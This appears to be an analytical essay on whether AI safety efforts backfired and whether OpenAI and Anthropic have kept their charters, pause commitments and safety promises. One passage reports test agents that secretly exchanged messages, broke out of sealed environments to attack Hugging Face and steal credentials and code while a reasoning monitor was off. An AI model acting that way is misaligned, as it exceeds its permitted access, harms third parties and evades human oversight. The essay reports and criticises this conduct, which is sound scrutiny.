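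*Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* (Shorten, 2015) illustrates the futility thesis with Hirschman's example of Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, Italian theorists who held that a democracy would still consist of a few rulers and many ruled. Friedrich Hayek used the jeopardy thesis when he warned that collectivism would endanger liberty.

### Why Hirschman distrusted claims of perversity

Hirschman accepted that actions often have unintended effects and that some policies do backfire. But he doubted that this happened nearly as often as people claimed, and he suspected that they made the claim partly out of vanity, because announcing a perverse effect made them look cleverer than everyone else. He also thought that people who claimed to know exactly how a reform would turn out had forgotten the lesson of unintended consequences, which is that the future is hard to predict.

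Some unintended effects are welcome, as when merchants who want only to get rich make a whole country more prosperous. Some policies have hardly any unintended effects, since nobody will blind himself to qualify for a disability benefit. Hirschman thought that side effects usually cancel only part of the good a policy does. Drivers who wear seatbelts may become a little careless and cause some extra accidents, but total deaths are unlikely to rise.

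Hirschman once tested a claim that a reform had backfired. In 1936 Colombia passed a law to help tenant farmers become owners, and according to most local accounts, landowners responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman went through the historical record and found that the law had done considerable good.

His last reason was that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing when something backfires and correcting it. Of his reasons, this one applies least well to AI. It holds for ordinary products, because a company can see that its chatbot is misbehaving and retrain it, but nobody could correct a disaster that killed everyone, which is the kind people in AI safety fear most. Somebody who accepts their premises should therefore think perverse effects more likely to go uncorrected in AI than in welfare policy, though this doesn't show that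 any particular effort has had a perverse effect.

Hirschman also found bad habits on his own side. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he advised reformers to stop claiming that history was on their side and to be wary of assuming that all good reforms support one another. He was hardest on the claim that disaster will follow unless people adopt a reform at once, which he called "impending-disaster" blackmail. After the Second World War, for instance, supporters of foreign aid warned that poor countries would otherwise fall to the Soviet Union. He thought reformers should simply argue that their policies were right and just.

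Resilience Alliance's *Hirschman's Rhetoric of Reaction* quotes his observation that people can always answer the dangers of action with the dangers of inaction. In arguments about AI, pause campaigners often warn that disaster will follow if nobody restrains the labs, and the labs reply that disaster will follow if careful companies stay out. Hirschman's advice to drop such threats doesn't help much here. A supporter of foreign aid could argue that helping the poor was just without mentioning the Soviet threat, but for someone who wants to slow AI down because it might kill everyone, that danger is the whole reason for the proposal.

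### Does naming the pattern refute anything?

Hirschman's critics said that classifying an argument does not refute it. In The Mises Review's *Tea for One* (1996), the free-market writer David Gordon complained that Hirschman classified his opponents' arguments instead of answering them. By then Hirschman had conceded the point, writing that finding one of his three arguments in use "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation". Gordon added that anyone who accepts a proposal's aims but opposes the proposal will almost have to make an argument that fits Hirschman's scheme. If so, the same arguments recur because there are few other ways to object, and their recurrence is weak evidence that they are false.

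Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, was more sympathetic, but he also held that people defeat an argument by showing that it is fallacious or doesn't apply to the case. Hirschman's three arguments are easy to misuse, but Dunn thought they could also convey very urgent warnings. A reviewer in the conservative magazine Chronicles made a similar defence of the claim that disaster is coming. Chiang Kai-shek failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

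Dunn and Gordon thought that Hirschman misread Burke, his founding example. Gordon said that Burke opposed the revolutionaries' goals from the start and believed they had achieved them. Dunn thought Burke's main fear was that remaking the state would destroy rights the French already had, which is a jeopardy argument. Since even this classic case is hard to classify, a critic of AI safety should be careful about which charge he is making.

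Shorten criticizes Hirschman for treating these arguments too much as calculated attempts to persuade other people, when speakers also use them to persuade themselves. People on either side of the AI dispute may do this. A researcher may convince herself that her project reduces risk, and her critic that everyone else has been foolish.

Hirschman's work is most useful as a reason to look harder at the evidence. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) argues that people should treat Hirschman's three theses as hypotheses and test them.

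### Sorting the charges against AI safety

The claim that warnings about AI drew founders into the race is a perversity argument. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's role in the founding of OpenAI is decent evidence for part of that claim. But the warnings backfired only if the danger from AI is greater now than it would have been without them. They also persuaded people to become alignment researchers, and a critic has to count those people as well as the founders.

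The complaint that safety work made AI products sell can be either a perversity or a jeopardy argument. It is a perversity argument if the critic claims that RLHF increased the overall risk from AI. It is a jeopardy argument if the critic accepts that RLHF made models better behaved but objects that it used up time people needed for harder problems. The jeopardy argument is easier to defend because the critic doesn't have to deny that RLHF did any good. Hoffman's objection that OpenAI had destroyed DeepMind's lead is also a jeopardy argument.

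Hoffman's other complaint, that OpenAI diverted money and talent from better work, is what Sunstein calls an argument from distraction. He discusses the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who worry that small interventions such as calorie labels reduce support for larger reforms such as taxes. Sunstein replies that a small reform could equally lead to a big one, and that critics need evidence that people would otherwise have adopted the big one. Hoffman's critics could ask him for similar evidence, because some of the people who went to OpenAI might never have joined a small nonprofit.

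A critic who says that safety advocates changed nothing is using the futility thesis. DeepMind's ethics board is an example, because no outsider can point to anything it prevented. Futility arguments are often fair about a single committee or grant, but they become less convincing as the problem gets bigger. Sunstein imagines an anti-smoking measure that would prevent 1,000 of the roughly 480,000 deaths that smoking causes in the United States each year. The measure would hardly affect the total but would still be well worth having. Likewise, if a safety team lowered the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, nobody would notice the difference, but with eight billion people alive, the team would save 800,000 lives on average.

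People sometimes say both that safety advocates started the AI race and that they had no influence on it. Hirschman pointed out that one effort can hardly be both counterproductive and without effect. The Chronicles reviewer replied that both can be true of different parts of a programme, as when some welfare money changes how poor people behave and the rest goes to administrators. The same could be true of AI safety, whose advocates may have had a lot of influence on when the labs began and very little on how the labs behaved afterwards. But a critic who believes this should say which effect he means each time.

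### The doomed rock climber

The most careful argument that AI safety backfires comes from philosophers who accept that AI threatens human survival. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Without chalk she will break a few bones, and with it she may die. They suggest that measures to make AI safe may be like the chalk.

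Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we introduce safety measures than if we don't.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

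It follows that people shouldn't introduce the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise is false.

To illustrate the argument, suppose AI has only two levels of power, and a first failure would kill 10,000 people at the lower level and 100,000 at the higher one.

| | Chance of first failure at lower level | Chance of first failure at higher level | Expected deaths |
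|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety measure | 80% | 20% | 28,000 |
| With the safety measure | 20% | 80% | 82,000 |

The measure makes an early failure a quarter as likely, but it almost triples the expected number of deaths because AI has more time to become powerful before it fails.

The argument applies only where a safety measure lets a dangerous thing grow, so it doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a front door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

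Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. This reply is weak because success has to last. Fallible people have to write the rules and the code, which limits how reliable any safeguard can be. Cappelen and colleagues also compare safety to hitting a smaller and smaller bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without aiming at anything. AI might help people improve their safeguards, but the balance between safety and danger would still fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for safety to fail.

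These are good reasons to think that perfect safety is very hard to achieve, but they don't show that failure is certain, and the numbers above depend heavily on that certainty. Suppose the safety measure also creates some chance that AI never fails. If that chance is greater than about 66 per cent, expected deaths drop below 28,000 and the measure is worth having. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics elsewhere, defend several doubts about whether alignment can succeed, including the worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Such doubts could reasonably bring the chance of lasting success below 66 per cent, but optimists and pessimists would then be arguing about a probability, and the answer could differ from one safety measure to another.

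Holists object that the argument puts too much weight on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give a good example. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, his first attack will be fifteen times deadlier, but you should obviously save it. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, people may as well prevent the smaller disasters on the way. But nobody can be sure a catastrophe is coming regardless, and safety measures might bring it closer, because AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so develop faster.

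Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious first failure, or that AI will do enough good to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that people may learn too slowly to keep up with such a fast-moving technology. They also consider a gamble on AI's benefits very speculative, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

But the holists have found a gap in the argument. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, but AI developers might not stop after a disaster that killed 10,000 people. If they carried on to the higher level and failed again, the total would be 110,000 deaths. A safety measure that prevented only the early failure would have reduced that to 100,000. So the case for withholding safety measures assumes that an early disaster would make people stop, or at least become much more careful, and Cappelen and colleagues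 do little to support this assumption.

Mitigation means limiting the damage when AI fails, like putting cushions under the climber. Its weakness is that damage is usually much easier to cause than to undo, and some of it, such as death, is permanent. Mitigation could also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Yet Cappelen and colleagues admit that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. They allow that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which the climber could use to climb and also grab as she fell. In the invented example, a measure that cut the deaths from any failure by two-thirds would reduce expected deaths from 82,000 to about 27,000, slightly fewer than if no measure were taken.

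Two comments on LessWrong's page for *AI Safety* raise a different problem. One reader accepts that the argument could apply to his own alignment methods, but points out that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising method. If developers will go ahead without a safety measure, withholding it won't hold them back, and the third premise fails. RLHF is evidence for the premise, because it made language models easier to sell. The premise is probably true of some safety measures and false of others.

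Another reader objects that people in AI safety mainly argue for a pause, which is like telling the climber to come down. He exaggerates, since many people in the field work on other things, but he is right that the argument doesn't count against a pause. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that it might support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. If the argument is sound, it weakens the case for safety teams at labs and strengthens the case for a pause.

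### What a claim of backfire needs

Sunstein reports a case from American pensions in which all the necessary evidence is available. Some employers began enrolling workers in retirement plans automatically, at a contribution of 3 per cent of pay that workers were free to change. Two legal scholars, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, argue that this often reduced total saving, because many workers stayed at 3 per cent when they would otherwise have chosen to save more. For example, out of 100 workers on equal pay, 50 might join on their own and save 7 per cent each, while under automatic enrolment 90 might join but save only 3 per cent each. More people would be saving, but total saving would fall by almost a quarter, from 350 per cent of one worker's pay (50 × 7) to 270 per cent (90 × 3).

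Bubb and Pildes offer a mechanism for how the policy backfires, which is that people tend to accept a default. Critics of AI safety can usually offer one too, but mechanisms are easy to invent. When American reformers proposed to take child support directly from absent fathers' wages, somebody circulated a long list of things that might go wrong, including that fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman commented that we learn very little about how common such reactions will be by imagining them. A critic needs evidence that the mechanism operated, such as Altman's account of why he started OpenAI.

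A claim of backfire also needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened otherwise. An economist can compare workers at firms with and without automatic enrolment, but nobody can compare our world with one in which Yudkowsky never wrote about AI, because, as Sunstein says, "history is run only once". Critics have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether anybody else was close to doing the same thing and how long rivals took to follow. They should also use the same counterfactual throughout. A critic who assumes that nobody else would have developed RLHF for years can't also assume that somebody else would soon have thought of its safety benefits.

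The size of the effect matters because, as with seatbelts, the harm may cancel only part of the good. Christiano and Habryka handled this better than most people because they at least estimated the same thing, how far ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward, though their guesses were weeks apart. Even an exact figure wouldn't show that the work backfired. Someone would still have to judge how much a lost week matters and compare that with whatever the work had done to make AI safer.

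Critics most often leave out the benefits, some of which are hard to see. If a safety team prevents an accident, the accident never appears in the news. Defenders can abuse this by claiming credit for any number of disasters that didn't happen, so they too should have to show how their work prevented one. Which benefits count also depends on the aim. Sunstein notes that a diet may make people thinner and unhappier, so it can succeed as a diet but fail to improve their lives. Similarly, RLHF made models more helpful, but people who agree on that can disagree about whether it reduced the danger from AI.

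### Backfire and self-contradiction

A critic who met all these requirements would have shown that an effort made things worse, but not that the people behind it contradicted their ideals. Suppose a researcher gives a public lecture on the dangers of AI. She thinks carefully about who might come, leaves out anything that would help a developer, and asks colleagues to check the text. An investor in the audience decides that something so powerful must be worth owning and starts a lab. The researcher practiced the caution she professed, and her lecture backfired badly only because she was unlucky.

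People can also contradict their ideals without any backfire. A lab that skips a promised audit because a rival is about to launch has contradicted its ideals, even if the model turns out to be harmless and saves lives.

Evidence that a project backfired is also evidence that the people behind it contradicted themselves if they had that evidence, or could easily have found it, and went on as before. This matters especially in AI safety because of the ideal of differential progress, which is to advance safety faster than capabilities. Anyone who professes that ideal takes on a duty to keep checking whether her work meets it, and if she never checks, she falls short of it even when the work turns out well. Open Philanthropy did part of this in 2017, when it considered Alexander's objections to OpenAI and wrote down how it would judge its grant. To find out whether Open Philanthropy contradicted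 itself, and not just whether the grant made AI more dangerous, a critic would have to look at what it did in the following years, as evidence about OpenAI came in.

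## Has OpenAI kept to its charter?

OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders when it published its Charter in 2018. It is now a company that was valued at $852 billion in its last reported funding round and plans to sell shares to the public. These changes do not by themselves breach the Charter, because OpenAI never promised in it to remain a nonprofit and warned that it would need "substantial resources". OpenAI did promise to spread the benefits of AGI widely, to put its duty to humanity first and to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and it has kept some of these promises better than others.

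### Broad benefit

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Once AGI existed, the nonprofit would govern it, and Microsoft, the largest investor, would lose its licence to the technology.

The company no longer caps investors' returns, and the nonprofit instead owns about a quarter of the shares. Under the old cap, if investors had put in $10 billion, their limit would have been $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received nothing until they reached it.

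| Profits to share out | Nonprofit's part under the 100-times cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

This leaves out employees' shares and the lower caps on returns that OpenAI planned for later investors. But it shows that the nonprofit now does better than before if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, and much worse if AGI makes the company richer than any in history, which is the possibility OpenAI had in mind when it wrote the Charter.

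OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, was worse for the nonprofit. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview from November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explains that the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no control and would have given money to health care, education and science. Whitmer belonged to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. Other nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned California separately. By May 2025 OpenAI had agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan as the latest step in nearly a decade of "continuous evolution".

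The attorneys general allowed the revised plan in October 2025, subject to 20 conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft got about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors got the rest. The foundation will get more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many, so outsiders cannot calculate the table's last row exactly.

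Whitmer, who helped apply public pressure, thinks it encouraged the attorneys general to take on a rich opponent, though it's hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. The campaign did not save the nonprofit's claim on AGI. Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the December plan and the final deal, and found that the nonprofit would have governed AGI only under the old structure. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's technology until 2032, even after AGI arrives. Whitmer calls this a "poignant loss".

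OpenAI committed in its Charter to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit. Selling some of that influence in advance did not break this commitment, but it left OpenAI with less influence to use for that purpose.

OpenAI's main defence is that it needs capital. Before the deal, it said that the new structure would let it raise the money its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. It then raised $122 billion in March 2026. The need for capital is a good defence against the charge that taking investment betrayed the founders, but a weaker one against criticism based on the Charter. Under the Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI helps someone else achieve it, so an organisation that meant this could decide that AGI had become too expensive to build on acceptable terms and help another developer instead.

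The criticism becomes immanent here because the pressure comes from the Charter itself, in which OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. Staying there costs more every year, and investors who provide such sums want more of the proceeds. OpenAI could therefore sincerely follow its belief about technical leadership and still give up much of what that leadership was supposed to secure for the public.

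OpenAI's second defence is the size of its foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. Later investment may have reduced its stake to 22.3 per cent, but at the March valuation that would still be worth about $190 billion.

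The foundation gave away only $41 million in 2025, though it had owned the new stake for just two months. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion. By December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Critics point out that American law would require a private foundation to spend about 5 per cent of its assets a year, or $9.5 billion on assets of $190 billion. The OpenAI foundation is not legally a private foundation, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. Still, Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of the year, and anyone who expects AGI that soon has little reason to give slowly.

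Altman puts more weight on access than on ownership. He wrote in April that OpenAI's goal was to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and that it buys so much computing power to make access cheap. Cheap access is a broad benefit, and the Charter doesn't specify that people must receive money. But customers can't decide how OpenAI uses AGI, and OpenAI can raise its prices.

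The changes to the mission's wording in OpenAI's tax filings are less damning than critics suggest. Fortune counted six changes in nine years, the last of which removed every reference to safety. But the Charter's own mission sentence, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, never contained the word "safe". The nonprofit's legal purpose has used almost the same words since 2020 and mentions safety only in a supporting sentence about what else the nonprofit may do. The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep that legal mission as it was. The tax forms do show how OpenAI chose to describe itself, and OpenAI, which employs many lawyers, presumably noticed the omission.

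### A duty to humanity

The hardest test of the Charter's claim that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity came on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave little other explanation. They had the legal power to dismiss him because they controlled the company completely. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, said at the time that he intended to step away after the transition, but he still chaired both the foundation and the company in 2026.

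There is little evidence that money defeated safety here, though people often tell the story that way. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The episode does show that the directors' power depended on people with other interests. Employees were about to sell some of their shares when the crisis began, and Microsoft had billions invested. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to "diligently act to minimize" such "conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders".

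The attorneys general tried to give the nonprofit firmer powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these conditions among others:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's board must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
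- The company must publish the Charter, and must report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- The foundation must warn the attorney general 21 days before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control.

These conditions give the attorneys general specific terms they can sue over. They also narrow the nonprofit's power, from managing the whole company to special authority only over safety and security. OpenAI has never explained publicly how it interprets those two terms. Investors who hold two-thirds of the ordinary votes can also remove a director, so the foundation chooses the board but can't guarantee that the directors it chooses will stay.

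Most directors of the OpenAI foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company, also sit on the company's board. When Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September, nine of the ten did. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who leads the safety committee. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would stay off the company's board. OpenAI met this condition about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, which left nine of the eleven directors on both boards.

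Shared directors are a problem only when the mission and the business conflict. The two boards had no reason to disagree on the day of the deal, but if a safe decision would cost the company billions, nine people would have to judge, as foundation directors, a decision they would regret as company directors. CalMatters asked OpenAI for more detail on how it would protect the foundation's independence, but OpenAI did not answer (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

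Six of the ten directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed as directors the chief executives of Nubank and BNY, two banks that buy its services. *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit that critics published in autumn 2026, draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit and reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the deal with California. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

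These ties don't prove that anyone made a decision for personal gain, and a bank that buys software isn't an investor hoping for a higher share price. But OpenAI promised in its Charter to "minimize" conflicts of interest, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could surely find directors who don't sell to it, buy from it or own its suppliers. This is the Charter's limit on conduct that OpenAI has most clearly failed to observe.

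The safety committee has a better record than its critics expected. Whitmer worried in 2025 that four part-time directors would be too weak to block a product worth billions. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed, had delayed others by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. This is progress compared with DeepMind's ethics board. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models Kolter meant or how long the delays lasted, and Not For Private Gain could find no staff assigned to help the committee. Taylor, who chaired both the company and the nonprofit, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", a description that almost ignored the committee.

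Kolter and Taylor were giving evidence in Musk's lawsuit to remove Altman and undo the conversion. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Because OpenAI won on timing, the verdict doesn't settle whether it betrayed its founding purpose.

In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, giving safety and alignment work as the reason (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November, Brockman expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Delaying a share sale for the sake of safety is what the Charter would lead people to hope for, though a company can have several reasons for waiting. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's right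 to appoint directors and the committee's powers will survive the listing.

### Research and caution

OpenAI promised in the Charter to do "the research required to make AGI safe". In July 2023 it made this more specific by creating a team called Superalignment, giving it four years to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves, and promising it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when its leaders left. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した*, a Japanese record of corporate misconduct, lists this as a broken public promise and describes the team as short of resources when it closed.

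The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not of what it would have later. If the company's computing power had doubled every year, the same amount would have been 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. Because the pledge ran over four years and had no yearly minimum, nobody could have proved after ten months that OpenAI was behind. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research, and it might in principle have spent the promised computing power there, but it has given outsiders no way to check. A company that makes a numerical promise to a team and then closes that team should at least publish the numbers. Until OpenAI does, it's reasonable to regard the promise as broken.

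OpenAI has also closed three other safety teams: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. *OpenAI Report Card* at one point dates all four closures to after the restructuring, but Superalignment closed well before it, and elsewhere the same audit spreads the closures over about two years. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, and the Charter doesn't promise anything about how OpenAI will organise its staff, so what OpenAI did when a danger appeared is better evidence of whether it has kept to the Charter.

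In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models as agents in sealed environments, and about 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole its credentials and private code. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

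In April, Altman wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when it was uncertain. By late June its staff had good reason to be uncertain, but they continued the tests. This is a strong internal criticism. Not For Private Gain also asks whether OpenAI broke the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The incident can't settle that, because people can make a terrible mistake about safety without thinking about money. To prove a breach, the attorneys general would need to know why staff continued the tests and whether anyone told the safety committee. California's attorney general is now investigating.

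OpenAI's written rules had fallen behind too. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company meant to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before it built any. In August it decided that a model called Astra might have reached that level in hacking, but it had not yet added the safeguards. It paused part of Astra's training and testing, tightened security and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and has since released Astra. The pause must have been expensive, and a company that cared only about speed would not have chosen it. But a company writes rules in advance so that it doesn't have to invent them while a valuable model is on hold.

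In November OpenAI let four outside groups begin examining its models and safeguards from within the company, an arrangement it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI had called independent audits important in 2023, so it was late in starting to act on that promise, but the arrangement is probably useful.

OpenAI's broader defence of its approach to safety is iterative deployment. Altman argues that society can't prepare for powerful AI in the abstract, so OpenAI should release each level of capability and let people find the problems before releasing the next. He recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2 and now thinks the worry was misplaced. The argument is reasonable for harms that people can notice and repair. It also fits the Charter, which doesn't promise to withhold models. But it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved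 hadn't been deployed and nobody outside OpenAI had had a chance to adapt to them.

### The promise to stop and assist

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has ever applied the clause under which it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it. The nearest thing came during the 2023 crisis when, according to press reports at the time, OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic about a merger and Anthropic declined. The directors did not publicly connect the approach with the Charter.

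The clause could apply only in a narrow case. Altman's own forecast puts AGI well within the two years of the clause's typical trigger, but a rival would also have to get close before OpenAI does. OpenAI and Anthropic have been roughly level, and while that continues, the clause doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing. This is the dangerous late race that the clause was supposed to prevent. Even if OpenAI fell well behind, the leader would have to agree to accept its help.

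OpenAI wrote the clause for a race with a clear leader, where it could have applied, and has left it unchanged in a race without one. A company that took the clause seriously would have either revised it or explained how it would decide when it applies. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether it still stands by the promise and what it has done to prepare.

The attorneys general have made the clause harder to drop quietly. Whitmer's interviewers at 80,000 Hours describe the whole Charter as still binding. The memorandum's wording is a little weaker, since it requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use". It is unclear whether a court would read that as a duty to stop competing. The answer matters to future shareholders because OpenAI has promised to help a competitor in certain circumstances.

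## Has Anthropic kept to the caution it professed?

The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic wanted a company that put safety first, so critics can judge it by its own high standard. Amodei described that standard in September 2026, writing that Anthropic had tried to prioritise "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Many who think it has fallen short share his fear of AI, and some still prefer Anthropic to its rivals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an instalment of his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for bold stands that cost it a good deal, but still found it frustrating because even the best available company may not be good enough.

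### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said its best model beat GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks. This surprised some early supporters. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in the company's first round, said he had understood that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern said a long talk with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with a similar impression. Gwern thought Anthropic would train frontier models to study them, but would release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first.

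Both men were recalling what they had understood from private conversations. Anthropic's published texts are less definite. *Core views* comes closest, in its account of how Anthropic held back the first Claude. A reader could reasonably have taken that account for a policy on releases.

Investors got a different impression. In April 2023, a month after *Core views*, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Raising money on that prediction implies that Anthropic meant to be one of those companies. The charge that Anthropic broke a promise about the frontier remains unproved, but the company seems to have let its safety-minded supporters and its investors expect different things, and events matched what the investors expected.

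Anthropic's decision not to release the first Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, is still good evidence of restraint. Had it been released then, Claude might have had ChatGPT's success. Nobody at Anthropic could have known how much the company was giving up, and the race began a few months later anyway, but Anthropic acted with the caution it professed even though doing so was expensive.

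### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. People worried about AI cared about the policy mainly because Anthropic promised to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Later versions changed the conditions for stopping.

| Version | When Anthropic must stop or delay | What could excuse it |
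|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its ability to build stronger models outruns its ability to meet the safety rules for them | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly |
| October 2024 | When a model in training matches one that already needs stronger security than Anthropic has in place | A competitor passing the same threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
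| February 2026 | When its leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Its own judgement that either condition is missing |

Time magazine reported the conditions in the last row when the 2026 version came out. In 2023, Anthropic could continue without its safeguards only in an emergency, but by 2026 it would stop only if it was both ahead of its competitors and alarmed about the risks.

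Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which makes a rule based on thresholds hard to apply.

Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, included the 2026 revision in a list of nine complaints that Mowshowitz reprints. He objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. He also objected to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had written a weaker one alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding rules on how it uses models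 inside the company. Amodei publicly defended both changes in reply, saying they were necessary for flexibility.

Some changes to Anthropic's safety rules came at convenient moments. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, objected that a company shouldn't weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. People do learn from experience where a threshold should be, but if a company can move a threshold it has to obey, outsiders need to see a good reason each time.

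Anthropic announced the 2026 revision openly, so it withdrew its promise rather than breaching it, but the original reason for the promise still holds. Anthropic made the promise in advance because a company under pressure will find reasons to continue. Competitors' recklessness is an odd reason for dropping the promise, since Anthropic already had reckless competitors in 2023 and they were a large part of why anyone wanted it.

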